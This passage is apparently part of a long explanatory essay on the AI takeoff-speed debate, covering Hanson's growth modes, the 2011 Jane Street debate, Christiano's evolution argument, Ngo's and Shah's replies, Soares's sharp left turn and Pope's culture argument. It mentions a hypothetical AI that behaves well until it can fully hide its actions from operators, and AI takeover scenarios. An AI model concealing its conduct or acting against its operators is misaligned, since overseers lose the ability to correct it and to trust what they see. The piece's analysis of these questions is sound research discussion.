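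The forecast depends heavily on how one fits the curve. Hanson also fits the data with a sum of four exponential modes, which works almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. This fit splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller changes, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years. The next doubling time could then be anything from less than three weeks (0.05 years) to four years.

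The preferred fit also matches actual growth poorly. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as farming or foraging, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. The fit also has the industrial mode drawing level with the older ones in 2020, which implies that world output was then doubling about every twelve and a half years. It actually doubles about every 25 years. A researcher who has modelled long-run growth, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that elaborate mathematics can tell us more than informal argument when the data are this bad.

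Hanson claims only modest support from the pattern. In a 2013 post he calls it a "useful, if weak, data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate to revise as evidence comes in. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but he counts only three occasions when growth sped up greatly and stayed fast. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new influence, but most new influences have not set off a new growth mode. This is a sensible reason to start with a low probability, but it gives little guidance on how much to revise that probability once the details of the new influence are known.

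### Do growth rates reveal the cause?

Yudkowsky expects the largest accelerations to come from changes to the process that produces improvements. For most of Earth's history that process was natural selection, and later it was the human brain. Hanson argues in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (June 2008) that, on this view, the arrival of humans should have accelerated growth far more than farming or industry did, but in his data the three accelerations are about the same size. He adds that writing, one of Yudkowsky's candidates for a major improvement in thinking, can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers.

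This comparison is weak for the arrival of humans. Growth is measured by brain size in the earlier mode and by output in the later one, and Hanson concedes in his paper that the two are not directly comparable. He also says in the 2008 post that he doesn't know enough about the first humans to comment on what caused their success.

Yudkowsky replies that population is a bad measure of how good a design is. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and is 20 per cent better at hunting. It will displace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is limited, the same territory will support fewer wolves. A great improvement in the brain could similarly leave the number of people unchanged. Hanson responds that if such improvements have no visible connection with past accelerations, Yudkowsky has less reason to expect an acceleration from AI.

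By 2011, Hanson was arguing that the first change, whatever it was that set humans apart, made the population they could support grow faster rather than immediately making it larger. On the figures in IEEE Spectrum, the population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over roughly two million years. That is slow for a species with a decisive mental advantage and more like what one would expect if useful knowledge accumulated gradually. As the wolf example shows, these numbers can't rule out an early leap in individual intelligence, but they do show that any such leap took a very long time to turn into power over the world. This is a problem for anyone who expects an AI to make the same transition in days. Yudkowsky replies that a computer could go through the same number of steps in far less time.

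### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against.

Much of the debate was about whether a mind's power comes from its architecture, the general design that lets it learn, or from its content, the many particular things it knows. Hanson compared a mind to New York. A better street plan in an empty desert would not attract many residents, because a city's value lies in its people and the countless things they do there. In the same way, he said, a cleverly designed AI that knew almost nothing would remain far behind a civilisation that had been gathering knowledge for a million years. (His picture of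 intelligence as many small tools is part of a separate dispute about general architecture.)

Yudkowsky used chimpanzees to argue that brain architecture made the difference. Their brains are much like ours and they have some skills that we lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but they don't outperform us in any branch of science. By his estimate, four chimpanzees have as much brain between them as one human, yet together they can't compete with one. When Hanson said that culture was the obvious difference, Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up human symbols as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. Kanzi had access to human culture and did remarkable things with it, but he didn't become a scientist.

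Hanson answered that most animals refuse to take orders, so chimpanzees may be missing from the workforce because nobody can domesticate them. He later added that people with low IQs can't do top-level science either, and that we have no reason to think they lack a special piece of brain architecture. The first reply explains why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs, but it doesn't explain why Kanzi, who was willing to learn, still progressed much less than a human child. The second reply is stronger because Kanzi could have lacked enough individual ability without lacking a separate mechanism.

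When Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on what had happened between chimpanzees and humans, Hanson agreed that something important had changed, but he wanted to know how many more such changes were available. He thought a machine in a basement would need a series of powerful insights that nobody else had before it could overtake the world. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough, since the change from chimpanzees to humans had cut the time needed to produce complex designs from millions of years to hours.

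Hanson did accept a sharp threshold in one case. A software copy of a brain that is almost right doesn't work at all, but a correct one knows everything the original knew. If computing were already cheap when the last technical obstacle fell, the first team to succeed could suddenly run a great many copies, though he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. So he objected to the idea of sudden gains from better architecture, but accepted that a system could gain suddenly by acquiring a vast amount of content at once.

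Before the debate, 45 members of the audience supported Yudkowsky's side and 40 supported Hanson's. Afterwards the count was 32 to 33, with many more undecided. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists two later continuations of the argument. In 2014, Hanson published *I Still Don't Get Foom* in response to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In 2017, he and Yudkowsky argued over what AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, implied about how complex a general AI has to be.

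### How a population becomes cleverer than its members

Research on cultural evolution supports Hanson's explanation. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a population as a collective brain, whose inventiveness depends on how many people it has, how well they are connected and how accurately they learn from each other. On this view, a technology can keep improving even if none of its users fully understands it, because each generation copies the most successful practitioners and a few learners happen to do slightly better.

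Henrich (2004) turned this into a model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical attempt falls short by an amount *α*, but attempts vary, and *β* measures how widely. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from the occasional learner who surpasses the person being copied, and it grows with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include such a learner. If *α* is eight times *β*, skill accumulates only in groups of more than about 1,670 learners. If slightly better copying reduces the ratio to seven, about 620 are enough. With that improvement, a group of 1,000 would go from losing its skills to improving them without anyone becoming more inventive.

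Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and Henrich argued that their population had become too small to maintain complex skills. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both the assumptions of such models and the archaeological evidence for them. The model's logic is sound, but it is still unclear how much of human cultural evolution population size explains.

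*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) provides more direct evidence that humans are unusually good at copying. The researchers gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, and much better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching. We would expect this if Hanson's account is right. But children of that age have most of their mental development ahead of them, so the result doesn't show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well on their own.

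Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that could invent, refine, combine and lose skills. They found that no amount of invention led to cumulative culture unless the group copied accurately enough. Part of the reason is that a skill with a probability *f* of surviving each generation has an expected life of 1/(1 − *f*) generations. Raising *f* from 90 to 95 per cent extends that life from 10 generations to 20, which gives people twice as long to improve the skill or combine it with another.

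Better copying can also take a group across the threshold between losing skills and accumulating them. Suppose that each existing skill leads, on average, to 0.07 new ones per generation through refinement and combination. The stock of skills is then multiplied by *f* + 0.07 each generation. At 90 per cent accuracy the multiplier is 0.97, so the stock shrinks to the level that occasional new inventions can sustain. At 95 per cent it is 1.02, and the stock doubles every 35 generations.

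This helps Yudkowsky as well as Hanson. Yudkowsky illustrates self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, in which each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more. The reaction kept growing, but it would have died out if that number had been slightly below one. Culture behaves the same way in these models, and Hanson says that it brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. A small change in individual brains could therefore have increased human power enormously, even if nearly all of the increase came through culture. That is what the first two premises of the evolutionary argument require. Hanson's explanation still includes the human jump but changes what it predicts for AI, because the threshold that humans crossed may no longer be there for AI to cross.

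### Can the gain happen twice?

Yudkowsky takes up this possibility in his 2013 report, under the heading "One-Time Gains", through a series of objections and replies. The first objection to his view is that there are far more humans than chimpanzees and they communicate far better, which could help explain why only humans landed on the Moon. The more of the achievement one credits to population and language, the less evidence it provides for the value of a better brain.

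The first reply is that brains and culture depend on each other, so their contributions can't simply be added together. If chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. A human who grew up without anyone else's knowledge wouldn't get to the Moon either. If ability and shared knowledge multiply each other's effects, a large role for one doesn't make the other less important.

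A defender of the one-time view can accept this and still point out that speech and writing changed how knowledge accumulates. Before them, most of what an individual learned was lost at death. A species can gain the ability to pass on knowledge only once, so an AI cleverer than us might gain nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. People can't transfer a complete skill to someone else or make thousands of copies of Einstein who share their thoughts, and AIs might do both. His imagined opponent answers that the first 1 per cent could still matter more than the other 99. A thousand people who share a little of their knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, while a thousand who share everything perfectly might lose to a hundred million who share a little.

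The skill model suggests that both sides are partly right. Raising copying accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent turned decline into growth. Raising it from 95 to 100 per cent has a less dramatic effect, increasing the multiplier from 1.02 to 1.07 and cutting the doubling time from 35 generations to about 10. But over a hundred generations, a group that copies with 95 per cent accuracy increases its stock of skills about sevenfold, while a group that copies perfectly increases its stock nearly 900-fold. The second improvement would therefore leave imperfect copiers far behind even though it crosses no threshold. Yudkowsky's historical example is the printing press, which came long after speech and writing. The Industrial Revolution that followed it seems to have brought greater returns than either of them. That is some evidence against a single threshold, though many things besides printing contributed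 to industrialisation.

Generality may be another one-time gain. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so no mind could be more general. This idea resembles the computer science result that a simple machine with unlimited time and memory can carry out any computation that another computer can.

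Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. With endless paper and patience, a person could simulate a genius by hand, step by step, without understanding any of the genius's thoughts. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra, so the human level doesn't seem to be the upper limit. A mind that could rewrite its own code to suit each new problem would be more general than ours. The best argument that minds can't be more general than ours is that people seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine, but this is weak evidence because they can't list the ones they can't imagine.

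Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones. He notes that every invention is in a sense a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI can't have a large advantage over people, but it is weaker against Hanson, who accepts that future machines will be vastly more capable than we are. A whole population of AIs could use the advantages Yudkowsky lists, such as copying minds and sharing thoughts perfectly.

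## Christiano's case that evolution was selecting for something else

Christiano accepts that humans abruptly became much more capable than the other apes. He explains this by arguing that natural selection steadily improves whatever it favors, and that it began to favor technology and culture only late. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so he expects no comparable jump in the usefulness of AI.

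### Progress on and off the target

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the premise that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself. He infers that somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI first, and that this version would already transform the world.

Humans look like a counterexample to gradual progress. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees have far less than a third of our technology. Christiano grants that if natural selection had mainly favored technological skill, this would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and tuning it a little more could radically expand what it can do.

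Christiano argues, in a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, that a chimpanzee's survival and reproduction depend little on the abilities that later made humans powerful. There is some overlap, or selection would never have produced humans. But the overlap is small enough that selection could have failed to produce simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology or culture. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that hardly affected the number of offspring may suddenly affect it a great deal.

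A made-up example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose natural selection makes 100 units of improvement every million years and divides them among abilities in proportion to how much each one affects the number of offspring. For five million years, cultural learning accounts for 1 per cent of that effect, so it gains 1 unit every million years. Its share then rises to 50 per cent, and it gains 50 units in the next million years. On AI Impacts' test, that is 50 million years of progress at the earlier rate in one million years, although the total rate of improvement never changed. A breeder who had given cultural learning half the weight from the start would have seen it gain a steady 50 units every million years.

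Christiano argues that natural selection favours skills that are useful now, not skills that only distant descendants will need. He adds that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on their knowledge even when their group gains a lot. So although intelligence eventually greatly helped humans reproduce, he doesn't think selection for reproduction was selection for intelligence all along.

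Christiano sees no counterpart to this in AI. A single training run may well start improving an ability that it wasn't improving before, but developers as a whole do not go from ignoring usefulness to seeking it. If general reasoning is very useful, they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get a crude form of it early. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would then already do a fair amount of valuable work. He adds that the more plausible it was to begin with that evolution was selecting for something else, the less we can learn about intelligence itself from the human case.

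### Did selection miss an easy improvement?

Ngo tests the argument in his 2020 essay by estimating two probabilities. He gives a 50 per cent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He asks about culture because an early form of it is easier to picture than an early form of science. He gives a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He describes all his numbers as very rough.

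Several readers took a yes to the chimpanzee question as evidence for a sudden takeoff, so "simple" needs a definition. In the comments, Ngo defines a simple change as one that moderate selection for early culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years, far less than the time since humans and chimpanzees split. If such a change was available, evolution oddly bypassed something useful, as Christiano's argument implies. If it wasn't, culture may be useful only when an animal's other abilities are already close to human, in which case selecting for culture from the start would have produced the same jump.

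By Ngo's account, chimpanzees have good general abilities, such as memory and abstraction, and good social ones, such as reading emotions. They lack the skills that culture depends on, including language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a simple language, although parrots have no trouble pronouncing words. Ngo considers three explanations:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
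|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful until other abilities are near the human level | 40% | A jump, because usefulness itself rises abruptly |
| Selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Smoother progress, if developers do aim at what is useful |
| It is too complex to acquire until other abilities are near the human level | 15% | A jump, because the skill may come quickly once its prerequisites exist |

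Part of his evidence that the benefits of culture come late is Lewis and Laland's finding that small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. Larger social groups might have a similar effect by giving each individual more people to learn from.

The argument for neglect by selection is that culture requires at least two individuals. An animal gains nothing from speech if no one listens, speakers may lie, and those who share useful information may get nothing back. But many animals have evolved altruism despite such obstacles, often by helping relatives first, and language might have started the same way. Ngo finds it hard to see why chimpanzees would have evolved altruism but not early culture if culture would have been even more useful. He still considers neglect by selection the most likely explanation, because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial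 selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

As for complexity, human infants learn language very easily. If that ability builds on general mental skills that took a long time to evolve, chimpanzees may have had no quick way to evolve it. Ngo gives the two explanations that suggest a jump a combined probability of 55 per cent, so Ngo is almost evenly divided about whether Christiano is right about the evolutionary history.

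### Will developers miss one?

Ngo is more doubtful that AI researchers will avoid oversights of their own. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed the approach that now underlies almost all of AI. Ngo also suspects that nobody who had watched chimpanzees, but had never seen a cultural species, would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture.

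A missed idea may matter more in AI than in most technologies because computing power keeps getting cheaper. If a new idea can be replaced by extra computing, cheaper computing makes the idea less important and progress smoother. But if the idea makes every unit of computing more productive, finding it later causes a larger jump. Ngo thinks AI used to fit the first case and may now fit the second, though he is very unsure.

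He also mentions a good reason to expect smoother progress. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, while a person can work alongside an AI and supply whatever it lacks, so a system with serious gaps can earn money long before it could work alone. AI is therefore less likely to remain almost worthless until one last ability is in place, even if researchers overlook something important.

One reader combined Ngo's two estimates. If Christiano's reply requires a yes to both questions, this gives it an 85 per cent chance of failing. That calculation treats the answers as independent, but Ngo says they are closely linked. Without that assumption, his estimates allow any chance of failure from 70 to 100 per cent.

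Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. He was criticising a rebuttal to one piece of support for a larger argument, and thought each step away from the main question made it more likely they were arguing about the wrong thing.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that neither question gets at Christiano's point. He says simple changes to chimpanzees could obviously make them better at culture, because otherwise humans would not have evolved. He also thinks what people are searching for matters more than how well they search. If developers were as clumsy as natural selection but kept whichever systems proved most useful, he would still expect a gradual takeoff. Clumsiness might even make progress smoother, because finding the kind of insight that led to nuclear weapons takes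 real understanding.

Christiano compares evolution to a physicist who has studied for years and then needs abstract algebra for research on general relativity. That background in physics makes the algebra easy to pick up. The physicist's scores on algebra tests would leap suddenly, even though their progress on physics tests had been steady. It would be strange to call the late start in algebra an oversight, because the physicist was trying to learn physics.

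Ngo answers that culture eventually helped reproduction a great deal, so one could equally well say that natural selection did optimize for reproduction, but badly. Shah accepts this as a possible description but finds it unhelpful. He doubts that a monkey whose mutation gave it a little culture would have had more children.

Shah may be right that the mutation would bring the monkey no extra children, but the implication for AI depends on the reason. If the monkey's companions would get most of the benefit from what it taught them, an AI company would still have a reason to build a system with a similar ability, because it could collect that benefit by selling the system or running many copies. But if a little culture achieves almost nothing for anyone, a company would have little use for it either, and aiming at usefulness would not make progress smoother.

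Ngo proposes a thought experiment that would distinguish these possibilities. Breeders repeatedly select the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects much smoother progress than in human history, at least if the breeders reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting progress about as abrupt as ours.

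### Yudkowsky's reply about possible minds

In September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay section by section and then discussed it with him. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology but less than 10 per cent of our impact on the environment. He concludes that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to an ape's mind can open up many new subjects at once.

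Building a nuclear plant, for example, takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Our ancestors never faced problems in any of these fields, but brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could learn all three. Yudkowsky regards this as a fact about which minds are possible, and it remains true when a company is searching for them instead of evolution. The company might find a similar addition before its less general systems have had time to change the economy.

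He concedes that aiming at generality should change the curve somewhat, and he finds it plausible that AI will first become general in a weaker form than our ancestors did. But he doesn't think this guarantees several years between that weak system and a far more powerful one, especially if its developers respond to an exciting result by giving it a hundred times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky also complains that Christiano never says how much ability a given amount of effort should produce. Christiano gives a reason to set aside the human example and then returns to smooth progress as the default. This criticism is fair, because showing that evolution had a different target weakens the evidence for a jump but does not show that AI will progress smoothly. Christiano's case for smooth progress depends on the history of technology, where he thinks extrapolating trends has worked better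 than other ways of forecasting.

### How different are chimpanzees?

Later in the discussions, Christiano questions whether the last stretch of human evolution added anything fundamentally new to the brain. He thinks humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or in the number of neurons in the cortex, along with more of the changes already under way in other primates. Brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and chimpanzees are exceptionally clever for animals. It would be quite a coincidence if humans succeeded for reasons unrelated to chimpanzees' success.

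If brain size explains most of the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans, an AI industry that steadily increased its computing power would pass through the levels in between. Christiano supports the premise by extrapolating from the effect of brain size among living people, which puts a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky replies that people with such low scores may mostly have damaged brains rather than small, healthy ones. The extrapolation is also shaky because brain size and IQ are only weakly correlated among people.

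Yudkowsky asks why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, are not much cleverer. Large dinosaurs could also have supported bigger brains more easily than apes, because the extra tissue would have used a smaller share of their energy. He concludes that hominins had better algorithms, which made additional neurons worth having. Christiano answers that elephants need much of their brain to control a large body, and that they may have far fewer connections between neurons than humans. Birds also get a lot of intelligence from small brains that use little energy. Mammals could presumably have done something similar and didn't, so we can't assume that selection will produce intelligence wherever an animal has the energy to support it.

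Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms had improved since the dinosaurs, but not that there had been a major innovation since humans split from chimpanzees. He replied that his model didn't require such an innovation in the same way, though he expected many changes to brain circuitry over that period. This concession is important because the elephant and dinosaur comparisons don't show that one small late change made an ape into a human. They support the value of good algorithms, but evolution could have built those up over a hundred million years.

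### Cheetahs and research assistants

In November 2021, Yudkowsky offered another explanation of how general intelligence could stay unprofitable until very late. For nearly all of human history, people could not use their intelligence to cross a plain faster than a cheetah. Someone investing in faster cheetahs would have been interested in falcons and ignored hominins. By the time people were clever enough to build cars, they already dominated the world. Similarly, general AI could perform worse than specialised systems at every profitable task, and so attract little investment, until shortly before it could take over.

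Christiano accepts most of the story but says it leaves out how AI will first become valuable. AI can help people who design robots or AI, whereas hominins could not contribute to the design of better animals by natural selection. A company will pay for a mediocre research assistant as soon as the work is worth more than it costs, and he expects that to happen years before any AI could take over the world. This reply works even if general intelligence is useless for most other jobs. It identifies an early source of profit that evolution lacked, which makes our ancestors' long insignificance a poor guide to AI.

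To Yudkowsky, an AI that can replace human designers sounds like one that is about to end the world or already has. Christiano is thinking of systems that first make human researchers somewhat more productive. He expects AI to take over AI research when it makes progress about as fast as people do, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast. If human researchers take a year to double AI's abilities, there is no obvious reason why AI would overtake them only once it can double those abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky asks when hominin intelligence was as fast as natural selection. Neither has a date, so this part of the human record is little help in estimating how long the corresponding stage of AI will last.

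### Forecasts and bets

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost any number, including AI companies' revenue, wages and test scores. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because his theory predicts much more about the final stage than about the years before it. Christiano found this frustrating, since Yudkowsky was also saying that events had counted against people who reason like Christiano.

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought regulation would make that hard, but agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Christiano also suggested that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, might quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by five years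 of stagnation or by a huge leap within two years. But he predicted that AI systems would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans.

They also disagreed about what the game of Go had shown. Christiano calculated that DeepMind's strongest program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra computing power and other complications, he put the program about ten years ahead of the trend. That is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, and Christiano's theory can explain it. Very few people worked on Go programs until a large laboratory took up the problem, much as evolution did not select much for culture until culture became useful.

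Christiano therefore expects jumps in neglected fields and much steadier progress in crowded ones. He agreed that his forecast depends heavily on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research, where many people are already investing. Yudkowsky thinks world-changing technologies have often started outside the mainstream. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were both odd prototypes built with a tiny share of the world's spending on transport and weapons.

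EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari video games from unusually little play, at first seemed to Yudkowsky to refute Christiano's view. Closer inspection suggested that it needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor from two years earlier. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a normal rate of improvement and conceded the point. It was a small point, because the result didn't test what happens in a crowded field with trillions of dollars at stake.

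### What developers can aim at

Christiano's argument works only if developers can measure and target the abilities that matter. Wanting useful AI isn't enough, because a training procedure can only reward what it can score. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text, for instance, and its usefulness depended on the resulting skills carrying over to other tasks. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls it "capabilities misspecification" when training produces abilities that differ from the ones developers wanted. An ability that training doesn't reward is in the same position as culture among chimpanzees, and it could lag for years and then improve abruptly.

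Christiano responds that developers also select among the results of training. They compare finished models, keep the methods that produced the useful ones and drop the rest. Models can therefore keep getting more useful even if no single training run directly optimises for usefulness. Ngo finds it plausible that this has worked so far, but expects it to become harder as AI systems generalise in ways that people don't understand.

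The defence is convincing for abilities that customers pay for and testers can easily check, such as translation or programming. It is much weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to sell. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI inclined to act against its operators' wishes. It would have good reason to behave well while it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing, but could act once it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment would then cause a large change in behaviour, and no product would have improved beforehand to give warning. Danger could therefore rise suddenly even if usefulness grew as smoothly as Christiano expects.

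Skill at AI research is a more favourable case for Christiano, because companies want it badly and it would drive a takeoff. But it is hard to measure. When Christiano asked whether one could track the rate of AI progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked what to put on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of work that a fixed budget can buy. Both are sensible, but somebody has to choose the tasks first, and an ability that nobody had thought to test could improve without showing up on the graph.

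## The dispute over which part of AI corresponds to evolution

Christiano compares natural selection with the people who decide which AI systems to build and keep. One can also compare natural selection with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, or compare training a model with a person's learning over a lifetime. From 2021 on, much of the debate was about which comparison is right, because the comparisons lead to different forecasts.

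All of them involve a learner and whatever produced it. An outer process searches for a learner and shapes it, while the inner process is the learning or thinking that the learner then does itself. In our own history, natural selection was the outer process and learning in the brain was the inner one. AI offers several candidates:

| What plays the part of evolution | What plays the part of a lifetime |
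|---|---|
| Gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each batch of attempts | The model's own reasoning during one attempt |
| Researchers, who try out designs and keep the ones that work | Gradient descent, which trains one model |
| Nothing, because engineers write the learning program deliberately | The program's learning from experience |

The last row gives the view of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome with a program's source code. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds*, which builds on his scheme, cautions that many of the parallels and contrasts people draw may be quite weak.

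### Soares's sharp left turn

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, described the feared jump in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and called it the sharp left turn. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the world more or less by itself. It wouldn't need training in each skill, just as humans reached the Moon without evolution having selected them for building rockets.

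Soares predicts that alignment, the match between an AI's goals and the ones its makers intended, will fail at the same time as the AI's abilities jump. Hunger and desire led our ancestors to eat and mate in ways that produced offspring. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares thinks abilities carry over better than goals because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards the ones people want.

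Soares says that a sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped the other animals without it. Some people expect a slightly weaker AI to come first. He replies that natural selection did produce humans, and that records for airspeed, altitude and cargo then rose abruptly. He mentions the usual answers, such as that culture was a one-time invention, but chooses not to argue with them. The post therefore states the prediction clearly but defends it only partially.

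Yudkowsky and Soares return to the human example in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. They point to the similar anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains to argue that AI might also cross a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. This argument doesn't require gradient descent to resemble natural selection, but it is still open to Hanson's objection that culture made the difference. Most of the book's discussion of evolution is about goals rather than speed. For example, people evolved to like energy-rich food, then invented calorie-free sweeteners.

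### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied to Soares in 2023. As Pope understands the argument for a sharp left turn, evolution was a slow outer process that built brains, and those brains then improved far faster than evolution could improve them. Gradient descent might similarly build something inside a model that gains abilities faster than gradient descent can add them. Pope accepts the account of evolution but thinks the human jump had a specific cause that is missing from AI.

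An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Natural selection slightly changes which genes are common, and the next generation starts learning almost from nothing. Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned, so children could start from their elders' discoveries. Learning in the brain, which is much faster than natural selection, could then build on itself from one generation to the next.

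Pope makes a rough estimate of how much faster it was. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each generation contains

2 × 20 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.3 billion

adjustments per person, where 31.6 million is the number of seconds in a year. Natural selection takes one step in that time. Even if only one ten-thousandth of the learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The estimate counts one adjustment to a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and Pope thinks the brain's adjustment is probably worth more.

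By the same arithmetic, culture overtakes genes once people preserve one part in 1.3 billion of what they learn. That is far below one part in ten thousand, so the change could have been very gradual. The archaeological record suggests it was, since hominins made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone farmed. Pope's mechanism explains why humans eventually advanced much faster than their genes did, but not how abruptly that should have begun.

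Pope sees no comparable bottleneck in AI. Human writing contains much of our accumulated knowledge, and models train on it directly. Developers also put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than dividing it among millions of tiny models and then deleting them. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, which reduced the need for full-size trials.

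Pope says that to get a jump like the human one, developers would have to create an inner learner, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He doubts that anyone would do this, even if they cared only about making AI more capable. One well-known method for teaching a model to learn new tasks quickly used 10 to 40 times as much computing power for the inner learning as for the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

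### Counting the steps in AI

A similar count for AI depends on which process one treats as evolution. Suppose a large model trains on ten trillion fragments of text and adjusts its parameters after every ten million, for a million adjustments in all. During reinforcement learning, suppose it reads and writes up to 100,000 fragments in one attempt at a problem. These round figures are about the right size for a large model.

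| Outer process | One outer step | Inner steps by one learner | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | One generation | 1.3 billion adjustments to a brain | Genes, and in humans also culture |
| Researchers | One new model | 1 million adjustments to the model | Data, code, methods and the finished model |
| Gradient descent | One adjustment to the model | 100,000 fragments read or written | A slight change to the model |

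The ratio alone does little to settle the dispute, because it depends on what counts as an inner step. Both AI figures are far below the one for evolution, which seems to support Pope. But if each fragment of training text counts as a separate step, the second row contains ten trillion inner steps, nearly 8,000 times as many as a human generation. The amount of useful learning that the outer process discards matters more, because a new way of preserving knowledge could suddenly make that learning available.

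Pope admits that developers train each new model from scratch, but he argues that reusing the computation from earlier models wouldn't help much, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every model uses *r* times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used 1/(*r* − 1) times as much as the latest, which is 11 per cent for *r* = 10 and 33 per cent for *r* = 4.

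The human case is very different. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 15,000 generations of 20 years. If the population had stayed the same size, people who kept everything earlier generations had learned would have about 15,000 times as much learning to draw on as one generation produces. This contrast is good evidence for Pope's view of training, where growth in computing power makes the learning discarded from earlier training runs small compared with the current run, but it doesn't cover what a model works out while people are using it.

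Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also look for new training data, such as by running biology experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists. But he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human transition, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. He also thinks developers could study both with experiments on existing systems.

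### Does an explanation make the human case irrelevant?

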